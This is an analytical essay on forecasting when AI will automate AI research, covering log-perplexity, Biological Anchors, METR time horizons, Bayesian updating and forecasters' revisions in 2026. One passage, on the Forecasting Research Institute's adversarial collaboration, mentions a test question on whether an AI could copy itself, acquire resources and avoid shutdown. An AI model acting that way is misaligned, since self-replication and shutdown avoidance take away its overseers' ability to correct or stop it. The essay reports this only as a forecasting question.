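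OpenAI has also published a metric for pretraining alone, log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and said that major abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity had appeared below 0.8. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that improvement became much faster in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. Pachocki still thinks that AI could set off a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

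The steep part of the curve may be less reliable than it looks. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects its shape is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. In the flat part, log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A forecaster who tracked only this metric would have concluded at the end of 2025 that AI had stalled since 2023, while METR's horizons had risen from a few minutes to about five hours.

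## From a trend line to a milestone

OpenAI can measure log-perplexity to two decimal places, but nobody knows the value at which an AI would be able to do all of AI research. Kurzweil's fifth premise requires such a threshold. Without it, even a forecaster who could predict the metric perfectly couldn't say when the milestone would arrive.

The dispute on Kurzweil's panel never reached the question of a threshold, because there was no metric for self-replicating nanomachines. AI has several metrics, and forecasters have tried to set thresholds for two of them: the amount of computation used to train an AI, and the time horizon.

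### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt in 2020, in a long report usually called *Biological Anchors*. Her forecast had three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation developers could put into training a single AI in each future year, given how much they would spend, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how efficiently their algorithms would use it.
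2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI.
3. Find the year in which the first amount reaches the second.

In the first step, better algorithms multiply the computation that chips provide. A method that trains an equally good AI with half the computation has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, so Cotra could combine chips and algorithms into one quantity, effective computation.

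The second step sets the threshold. Nobody had trained a human-level AI, so Cotra could not measure the threshold and estimated it from biology instead. A human brain, on her central estimate of its speed, performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years or so. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history together performed perhaps 10⁴¹. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ operations to train. Cotra put most of the weight on estimates between the two biological extremes, and her median date was in the early 2050s.

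Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post-mortem, gives that median as 2053. It judges the framework largely sound but the date about twenty years too late. AI did improve mainly because developers used more computation, as Cotra had assumed. The milestone has not arrived, so nobody can check the date yet. "Too late" here means later than most of today's forecasts, which run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

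The inputs to the first step are easier to score. The post-mortem relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison of Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model with data from Epoch AI. Davidson had added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median to 2043. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation. She didn't account for developers making training runs longer, and she badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

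Cotra based her estimate mostly on one study of image-recognition programs. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers had cut the computation needed to match a 2012 program by a factor of 44, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because she thought researchers would make faster progress on a narrow, well-defined test than on human-level AI, which nobody could yet train. Later research pointed toward a higher rate instead. Matching an old program was an easy task with few gains left to find, and algorithms improved much faster at the frontier. Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

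By Epoch AI's figures, the computation used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, so effective computation grew nearly 11-fold a year. With the same growth in computation but Cotra's figure of 30% a year for algorithmic efficiency, effective computation would have grown 4.7-fold a year. A thousandfold increase would then take 4.5 years instead of 2.9.

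All of this concerns how fast developers approach the threshold, but there is little evidence on whether Cotra put the threshold in the right place. Training runs have passed 10²⁴ operations without producing an AI that can do everything a person can, which counts against the lowest of the biological figures. Beyond that, Astral Codex Ten argues that the anchors fit how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it "subjectively feels" from the goal, but this is an impression, and people who work on the same systems have very different ones.

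The faster the growth, the less an error in the threshold changes the predicted date. At 11-fold a year, an error of a factor of a thousand shifts the date by less than three years, and going from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ takes under 17 years. But developers would have to multiply their actual computation more than a billionfold in that time. If spending stops growing first, a threshold near the top of the range could be out of reach for many decades, while one near the bottom would hardly be affected.

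### How long a horizon is long enough?

METR's time horizon seems to offer a more natural threshold, because its unit is human working time. People know roughly how long research projects take, so they can ask what length of project an AI must complete before it can do AI research without them. If H₀ is the current horizon, H the threshold and D the doubling time, the wait is

D × log₂(H / H₀).

The table starts from METR's May 2026 estimate of Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon, which was at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and about 3.1 hours at 80%. The four-month doubling time is the recent pace, and the seven-month one is METR's original estimate for the years since 2019.

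| Threshold | 50% success, doubling every 4 months | 50% success, every 7 months | 80% success, every 4 months | 80% success, every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 14 months | 24 months | 23 months | 40 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 49 months | 37 months | 65 months |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 34 months | 60 months | 44 months | 76 months |

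With a one-year threshold and 50% success, lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven adds 21 months to the wait. If the doubling time stays at four months, raising the threshold from one month to three years adds 20 months, and also requiring 80% success adds another ten months. Two forecasters who accept the same METR curve can therefore place the milestone two and a half years apart.

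*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has already cut the horizon he requires for the milestone from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, this brings the milestone forward by about six months. If they double every seven months, it does so by about eleven. He may well be right, but METR's data can't confirm that a one-year horizon is enough.

The case for a low threshold is that people usually split a year's work into pieces and check each one, so an AI with a one-month horizon might manage a year-long project in twelve parts. If it succeeded at each part 80% of the time and never noticed its failures, it would complete the project about 7% of the time. It would usually finish if it reliably noticed its failures and tried again. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how well an AI finds its own mistakes, which a time horizon doesn't measure separately.

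The starting value is also uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The ends of that range are almost four doublings apart, or about 15 months at the four-month pace.

METR has since added much longer tasks and described the new results in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 would reach a working year in about 20 months, around May 2028. The table's four-month estimate, counted from May 2026, gives September 2028.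 Half a year of new data and a new set of tasks moved the date by about four months, less than Kokotajlo's change of threshold did.

### What a 50% success rate leaves out

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the excitement over Mythos Preview in May 2026. He argued that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that current AI's main weakness is unreliability. METR's chart covered only software tasks and had no data for success rates of 95% or 99%. Epoch AI had made a similar point about earlier models, noting that real tasks often require success rates of 95% or more.

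In METR's formula, Mythos Preview's two horizons, 16 hours and 3.1 hours, determine how steeply its success rate falls with task length. Extending the same curve gives a horizon of about half an hour at a 95% success rate and about four minutes at 99%. If the curve keeps its shape as AI improves, requiring 95% instead of 50% delays every date in the first column of the table by about five doublings, or 20 months, and requiring 99% delays them by about 31 months.

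METR has a practical reason to prefer 50%. With 228 tasks, three with faulty instructions or a faulty marking program would be enough to keep a perfect AI below 99%. A few bad tasks affect the 50% estimate much less. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the metric but accepts that models have improved at a similar rate whether the bar is 50% or 80%. As long as that remains true, Marcus's objection makes the milestone later by a fixed number of doublings but doesn't invalidate the trend.

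The required success rate depends on what happens to the failures. A 50% success rate can be very useful to a programmer who tests an AI's work and discards the bad half, but not to a company that sends the output straight to customers. An AI that did all of AI research would have no human colleague to catch its mistakes, so a forecaster who uses the 50% horizon for that milestone needs to explain what would catch them.

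Marcus also warned against the "trillion pound baby fallacy", the assumption that a baby who doubles in weight in four months will go on doubling until college. Like most people who point out that exponential growth ends, he didn't say when. His one checkable claim was a "strong intuition" that Mythos Preview would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from paid online jobs.

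### Benchmark tasks and real work

A time horizon depends on the set of tasks as well as the AI. Nguyen and Fithian define it using p(t), an AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, averaged over tasks of that length in some collection. The horizon at success rate q is the value of t for which p(t) = q. A different collection of tasks gives a different p, and so a different horizon for the same AI.

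In a January note on the metric's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but that horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If they doubled every four months, these shorter horizons would take 21 to 27 months to reach the software level METR reported. METR also put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

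METR's software tasks also differ from ordinary work because each comes with complete instructions and a program marks the result. METR advises reading a "two-hour task" as one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours, since someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner. The original task set had only 14 tasks between 1.5 and 3.5 hours long, according to the critique *How to game the METR plot*. Most of them were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which developers deliberately train their models to do.

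To see how much automatic scoring matters, METR (2025) gave an AI agent 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts, but METR's staff read the passing code and found none of it ready to use without changes. It lacked documentation or tests of its own, or was untidy.

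In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work to estimate the length of task at which AI agents succeed 80% of the time inside each company. His estimate was 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. He also estimated the benchmark horizons of the same companies' models from their scores on Epoch AI's index, using the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the internal figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

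The benchmark side of this comparison is an extrapolation, but it looks about right. Naam's ratio implies an 80% horizon of nearly nine hours for OpenAI's model. Starting instead from a 50% horizon of one working week, and assuming the same ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons as Mythos Preview had, gives almost eight hours.

The people Naam criticizes had already expected part of the gap. By his own account, METR had recognized that an expert in a particular field might need as little as a tenth of the time its tasks are rated at. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, had also said that benchmark times and real working times could differ considerably, and it has since revised its forecasts. A tenfold correction would shrink Naam's gaps to factors of about three and four, or two doublings at most.

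In METR's original study, Kwa and colleagues also rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as irreversible mistakes and unclear signs of success. AIs did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate to the less messy ones. If the same is true of real work, the gap only postpones the milestone. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take about 20 months at one doubling every four months.

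Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. The success rates that OpenAI published for March and October allow a rough check. An independent calculation, which draws METR's kind of curve through each month's rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks, gives these horizons:

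| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time | Further time to a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months | about 4 years |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months | about 20 years |

The same agents, doing the same work for the same researchers, seem to be four years from a one-year horizon at a 50% success rate and twenty years from it at 80%. At 50% they have improved almost as fast as METR's benchmark suggests, but at 80% they have barely improved, as Naam says. The lower row, for 80%, is much less reliable because it extends each curve to tasks far shorter than the ones the figures cover. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate.

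Still, the 80% horizon could plausibly lag, because some requests fail due to poor instructions or broken tools, and a better AI can't always overcome these problems. If one request in six is impossible to complete, no AI can succeed on much more than 83% of them, and the 80% horizon stays short however capable the AI becomes. METR's tasks are carefully written, so few fail for these reasons. The 80% horizon inside a company may therefore depend as much on how people ask for work as on what the AI can do.

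Averages over all tasks also hide large differences between kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that from August to October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. If the milestone is an AI that can do all of a research job, its date depends on how soon the AI can do the hardest part.

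### Metrics with a natural end point

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached one milestone, an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research, including jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't set a success rate or limit how much help the system may get. People had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents working alone still failed at about two-thirds of tasks that long. Someone who expected an intern to finish a day's work unaided more often than not would conclude from the same data that the milestone is still ahead.

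The share of research that AI does looks like a better metric because it has an obvious threshold at 100%, much as a genome has a fixed length. Anthropic, for example, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research work in August. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, which has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

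But unlike a genome, which stays the same while people sequence it, the work left for researchers changes as AI takes over tasks. They spend their time on the remaining ones, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. Anthropic's definition also allows for human supervision, so Claude could lead 100% of the work while people still decided what was worth doing.

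METR's November update includes some tasks of that sort. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that does all of AI research would have to design good tests, but the count of useful designs starts at zero, so there is no doubling time to extrapolate.

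## When data settle a disagreement

Each of Kurzweil's five premises holds only for some technologies or some periods, so data rarely give the date of a milestone. They might still settle an argument between two people about that date. This depends on what "settled" means, and there are at least three possibilities:

- *A forecast date passes.* Everyone can then check whether the milestone has arrived, provided they agree on its definition.
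- *An intermediate prediction comes true or fails.* The two sides agree in advance on something they can observe sooner, and on what each outcome would mean.
- *The two sides come to agree.* At least one of them changes its mind.

Any of these can happen without the others. The date Kurzweil predicted for a self-replicating nanomachine passed in 2026 without one, but this was only weak evidence for the laureate's view. People can also come to agree on a date that turns out to be wrong.

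Waiting until the predicted date is the most reliable way to settle a disagreement, but the answer comes too late for anyone who needs to prepare. Predictions about earlier events can settle it in time, but only if the two sides disagree about those events.

### What an observation can change

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows why. For two rival views, A and B, it can be written

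odds of A after = odds of A before × (chance of the observation if A is right ÷ chance of the observation if B is right).

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. If A and B made the observation equally likely, the ratio is 1 and the observation gives nobody a reason to change their view, however impressive it is.

Suppose one forecaster expects AI time horizons to double every seven months and another expects them to double every four. After a year, they expect 1.71 and 3.00 doublings, a difference of 1.29. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings, and METR then measures 3.00 doublings, the likelihood ratio is e^(1.29² / (2 × 0.7²)), or about 5 to 1 in favour of the four-month forecaster. The same measurement would not affect several other disputes about the same milestone.

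| What the forecasters disagree about | Doublings each expects in a year | What a measurement of 3.0 favours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time: seven months or four | 1.7 and 3.0 | Four months, by about 5 to 1 |
| Threshold: a one-month horizon or a three-year one | 3.0 and 3.0 | Neither |
| Whether growth will stop in three years' time | 3.0 and 3.0 | Neither |
| Whether benchmark tasks resemble real work | 3.0 and 3.0 | Neither |

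Evidence of 5 to 1 narrows a disagreement but doesn't end it. Someone who gave the four-month view a 20% chance beforehand should now give it about 57%, and someone who gave it 80% should give it about 96%, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to 38. A second year at the same pace would nearly close the gap. The two views would then predict 3.4 and 6.0 doublings over the two years, and a measurement of 6.0 would favour the faster one by about 850 to 1.

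New data therefore tend to settle disputes about doubling times, as long as the measurements stay good. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, corresponds to a standard error of about 0.95 doublings if it is a 95% range. With an error that large, the first year's evidence favors one doubling time over the other by only about 2.5 to 1.

The absence of an event can be evidence too, but only for people who thought it might happen. Before writing Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), its author had thought unusually fast AI progress in 2025 quite plausible. When that progress did not come, he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated before 2028. He also saw a reasonable case that the year's steady progress made METR's trend more trustworthy, which would raise the chance of full automation by 2033, though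 he thought the reasons for expecting a later date were stronger. One year's data can therefore count against an early date and in favour of a somewhat later one.

### Two famous bets

To make a bet, two people have to write down an intermediate prediction. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet on the price of metals. Ehrlich had warned that a growing population would run short of resources, while Simon argued that people would find new supplies and substitutes. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put $200 on each. If the combined price, adjusted for inflation, had risen after ten years, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it had fallen, they would pay him.

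The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but the five metals lost more than half their value. In 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, which settled the bet.

Simon's win over Ehrlich did not settle the argument, because metal prices over one decade depend heavily on recessions, interest rates and the starting year. According to later calculations, Ehrlich would have won the same bet in more than half of the ten-year periods since 1900. Suppose prices had a 65% chance of falling if Simon was right and a 40% chance if Ehrlich was right. Simon's win would then favor his view by only about 1.6 to 1, even though he won by a wide margin.

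In the 1990s Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on fifteen trends that included global temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Simon refused because his predictions were about human welfare and most of these trends measured the environment. He could have expected every one of them to get worse and still thought that people's lives would improve. He and Ehrlich had always disagreed partly about which metric mattered, and data on metal prices could not settle that.

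In 2002 Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil $10,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges hold typed conversations with people and a machine and try to identify the machine. Kurzweil and Kapor wrote unusually detailed rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and must also do well when the judges rank all four candidates by how human they seem.

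The bet's rules set a threshold, which the nanotechnology panel lacked. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. But those conversations lasted five minutes, so the result doesn't decide the bet under those rules.

Kurzweil and Kapor's bet will have a winner, but the result may be weak evidence of who understood AI better. If a computer first passes the Turing test in 2031, Kapor wins, though Kurzweil will have been much closer than the experts who, by his account, expected human-level AI to take a century. If one passes in 2028, sceptics can still say that imitating a person in conversation is different from thinking like one.

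### Scoring a scenario before its date

A long-range forecast is easier to test if it includes intermediate milestones. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the author gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wished it had been more precise and had included earlier milestones. The author therefore worked out what would have to happen before 2027 for the prediction to be likely, and argued that the prediction would probably fail.

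*AI 2027* did include intermediate predictions, but people still disagreed about how well these matched events. One exchange, on the AI blog Second Thoughts, was about the scenario's own scorecard, which put progress at 65% of the predicted pace. A critic objected that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The score for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up people's work, was only 17%. The reply cited AI companies' revenue, which had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

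Both sides accepted the numbers but disagreed about which ones mattered most, and nobody had decided in advance how much each should count. They also disagreed about what the scenario had predicted. The critic counted a forecast about AI propaganda that, according to the reply, came from an older scenario.

### Forecasters who looked for common tests

The most careful attempt to find tests that could settle a disagreement followed the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Specialists and superforecasters there forecast and debated threats to humanity for several months but still disagreed. At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

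In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group of 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds as much as possible.

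One of the best questions the researchers found was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organization would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They estimated that learning the answer would narrow the twenty-point gap between the two groups by about one percentage point. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

A short calculation shows why good questions are so hard to find. Suppose the worried forecasters give a question a 60% chance of the answer "yes", and the sceptics give it 20%. Suppose also that a "yes" would raise the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe from 0.12% to 0.5%, and a "no" would lower it to 0.025%. The worried group should then expect the sceptics to move by

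(60% − 20%) × (0.5 − 0.025) = 0.19 percentage points.

If both groups thought a "yes" equally likely, the first bracket would be zero. Either answer might still narrow or widen the gap, but nobody could expect it to close on average. In this example, the groups disagree strongly about what will happen by 2030, and a "yes" makes the sceptics four times as worried. But they start from such a low probability that the gap of almost 20 points hardly changes.

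The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. As 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out, even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that time was 30%, compared with 40% for the worried group. This question covered more outcomes than the one about 2100, so the answers to the two aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that much of the disagreement was about how soon powerful AI would come and how quickly people could adapt to it.

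The two sides' forecasting records so far also give little reason to trust one over the other. When the institute later scored the tournament's short-range questions, it found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. With only 169 participants, it could have missed a weak one.

Some individual questions did favour one group's forecasts over the other's. For example, AI achieved a gold-medal result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, which the specialists had considered nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters had. That is decent evidence that the specialists better understood the speed of AI progress in mathematics. It is little evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, since someone can expect rapid progress and also expect people to control the result.

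### Why some forecasters moved in November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, produced the sharpest recent change of mind. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, as writing that his median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" had moved from about 2030 to 2027. This milestone is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

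Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called METR's report the biggest single reason for the change. All six now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. From METR's figures, they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Less than three months earlier, they had considered this very unlikely, and even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, gave it a chance of under 4%.

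They then approximated Bayes' rule by computer. Their model produces many possible futures, each with different assumptions about, for example, how much AI helps researchers. They discarded the futures that did not match METR's estimate for November, and the median date in the rest was February 2027. When they also required the futures to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because recent growth then looked slower.

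This procedure works well if the model is sound, but the surviving futures come from its extreme edge. An observation that had a 4% chance under the model may mean that the model is wrong, in which case its remaining futures are a poor guide. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed and reached no firm conclusion. They also tried simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One extended the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose promising experiments, and gave July or September 2027 without assuming further acceleration. Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

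The group had previously revised its dates in both directions. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. By the spring, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) hardly changed the dates and reported somewhat more confidence in them. METR's estimate contradicted the assumption that had lengthened the forecasts a year earlier, which helps to explain why the group changed its dates so much.

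### Why others moved less

How much a forecaster should change their view depends on how much they trust METR's estimate. Suppose they give a speed-up this large a 4% chance of being real, and think METR would report it 80% of the time if it were. If METR would report it by mistake only 2% of the time, a report from METR raises that chance to about 63%. If METR would report it by mistake 20% of the time, the chance rises to only 14%.

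Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge the chance of a mistake. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw it. One sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones, and METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate badly needs more and better evidence.

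Mowshowitz hardly changed his mind, for the opposite reason. METR's result did not surprise him because he already believed what the AI companies were saying about their pace. He noted that Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, so his estimate and Lifland's are now quite close, though only Lifland changed his mind much.

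The economist Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings, then partly withdrew his endorsement. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he disputes the cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 without any help from AI.

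Tadepalli also doubts what Anthropic's staff say about their productivity. For AI alone to explain the acceleration, each researcher would have to work about seven times as fast. He calculates that Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the newest models rather than return to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3 times per researcher and 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress.

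The survey compares new AI with older AI, so it leaves out GPT-5.2's contribution, and Tadepalli expects the true effect to be larger. Multiplying his two figures gives a speed-up of about 1.4 times, well short of a doubling. His explanation therefore accounts for much of METR's estimate, but either something else also contributed or the acceleration was smaller than METR estimated. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also found that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, as Naam reports, but they could not say how much came from AI.

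Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli replies that METR studied only AI research. METR's results therefore provide no evidence about whether other kinds of work need data that AI companies can't quickly collect.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees strong evidence that AI research will soon be automated, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. More research labour has already sped up progress without a shortage of computing power preventing it. This is evidence against some economists' prediction that such a shortage would limit progress early, though it could still do so later. Davidson also argues that anyone who accepts the faster pace but doubts that AI caused it should conclude that progress is easier to produce than they thought. Tadepalli's explanation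 partly avoids this conclusion, because extra chips could speed up progress even if it had become no easier to produce.

Naam objects to the metric. Weeks before METR's report, he argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that a runaway acceleration was not imminent. He still holds that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, and a faster rise in a benchmark index does little to change that view.

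Lifland changed his forecast because METR's report changed his view of Kurzweil's fourth premise, which concerns how fast progress is accelerating. Tadepalli partly disputes the same premise, since extra chips might explain the acceleration and a company can't keep increasing its supply of them that fast. He also disputes the fifth premise in the case of all white-collar work, because he doesn't accept that a metric for AI research can show when that milestone will come. Naam also mainly disputes the fifth premise.

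If Anthropic published how fast its experimental computing had grown, Tadepalli's explanation would gain or lose a lot of support within a day. Waiting until the end of 2027 would take longer, and the two possible outcomes would not be equally informative. Suppose Lifland gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving by then and a sceptic gives it 5%. Its arrival would favour Lifland by 12 to 1, but its absence would favour the sceptic by only about 2.4 to 1. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, though its authors urge companies to slow down. If companies do, the date will pass without testing the forecast.

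### Knowing before it is almost over

On Econlib (October 2005), the economist Arnold Kling raised a harder problem for testing Kurzweil's ideas when he asked how people would know they were on a path to much faster growth "until we are almost there". In the essay he was discussing, Kling took Kurzweil to imply that productivity growth would double every decade, from 3.5% a year to 7% and then 14%.

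If productivity growth rose smoothly, output per hour would be 23% higher after five years, against 19% with steady growth. A single recession could hide that difference. After ten years output per hour would be 66% higher instead of 42%, a difference economists could hardly miss. Economic data could therefore settle the disagreement in about ten years, and by 2015 American productivity was growing by well under 2% a year. Kling had also suggested that output per person might be more than five times its 2005 level by 2025, but it was about 1.3 times that level.

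This failure is weaker evidence against Kurzweil than it seems. One of Kling's readers, Barkley Rosser, objected at the time that the rate of innovation could double without productivity growth doubling, if each innovation brought smaller gains. Kurzweil could make the same objection, because Kling was the one who translated his theory into productivity figures.

There is less time to notice acceleration in AI research. Suppose a milestone is ten years away at the old pace, but the pace doubles every year. The milestone then arrives in three years, by the formula used for the laureate's century. After one year, only 14% of the required progress has been made. A study like METR's could detect that the pace has doubled, but nobody can yet tell continuing acceleration from a single jump. After two years, the pace has doubled again, which makes a single jump much less plausible. By then 43% of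 the progress has been made, and the rest takes one more year.

Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing warning signs in advance. They suggest that planners revise any assumption of a distant date once AI can complete software projects that take several weeks on its own, or does more than half of AI research. Agreeing on the signs beforehand would at least stop people from moving the threshold later. But in the three-year example, anyone who wants two years' notice has to act after the first doubling, when a one-off jump is still a reasonable explanation for it.
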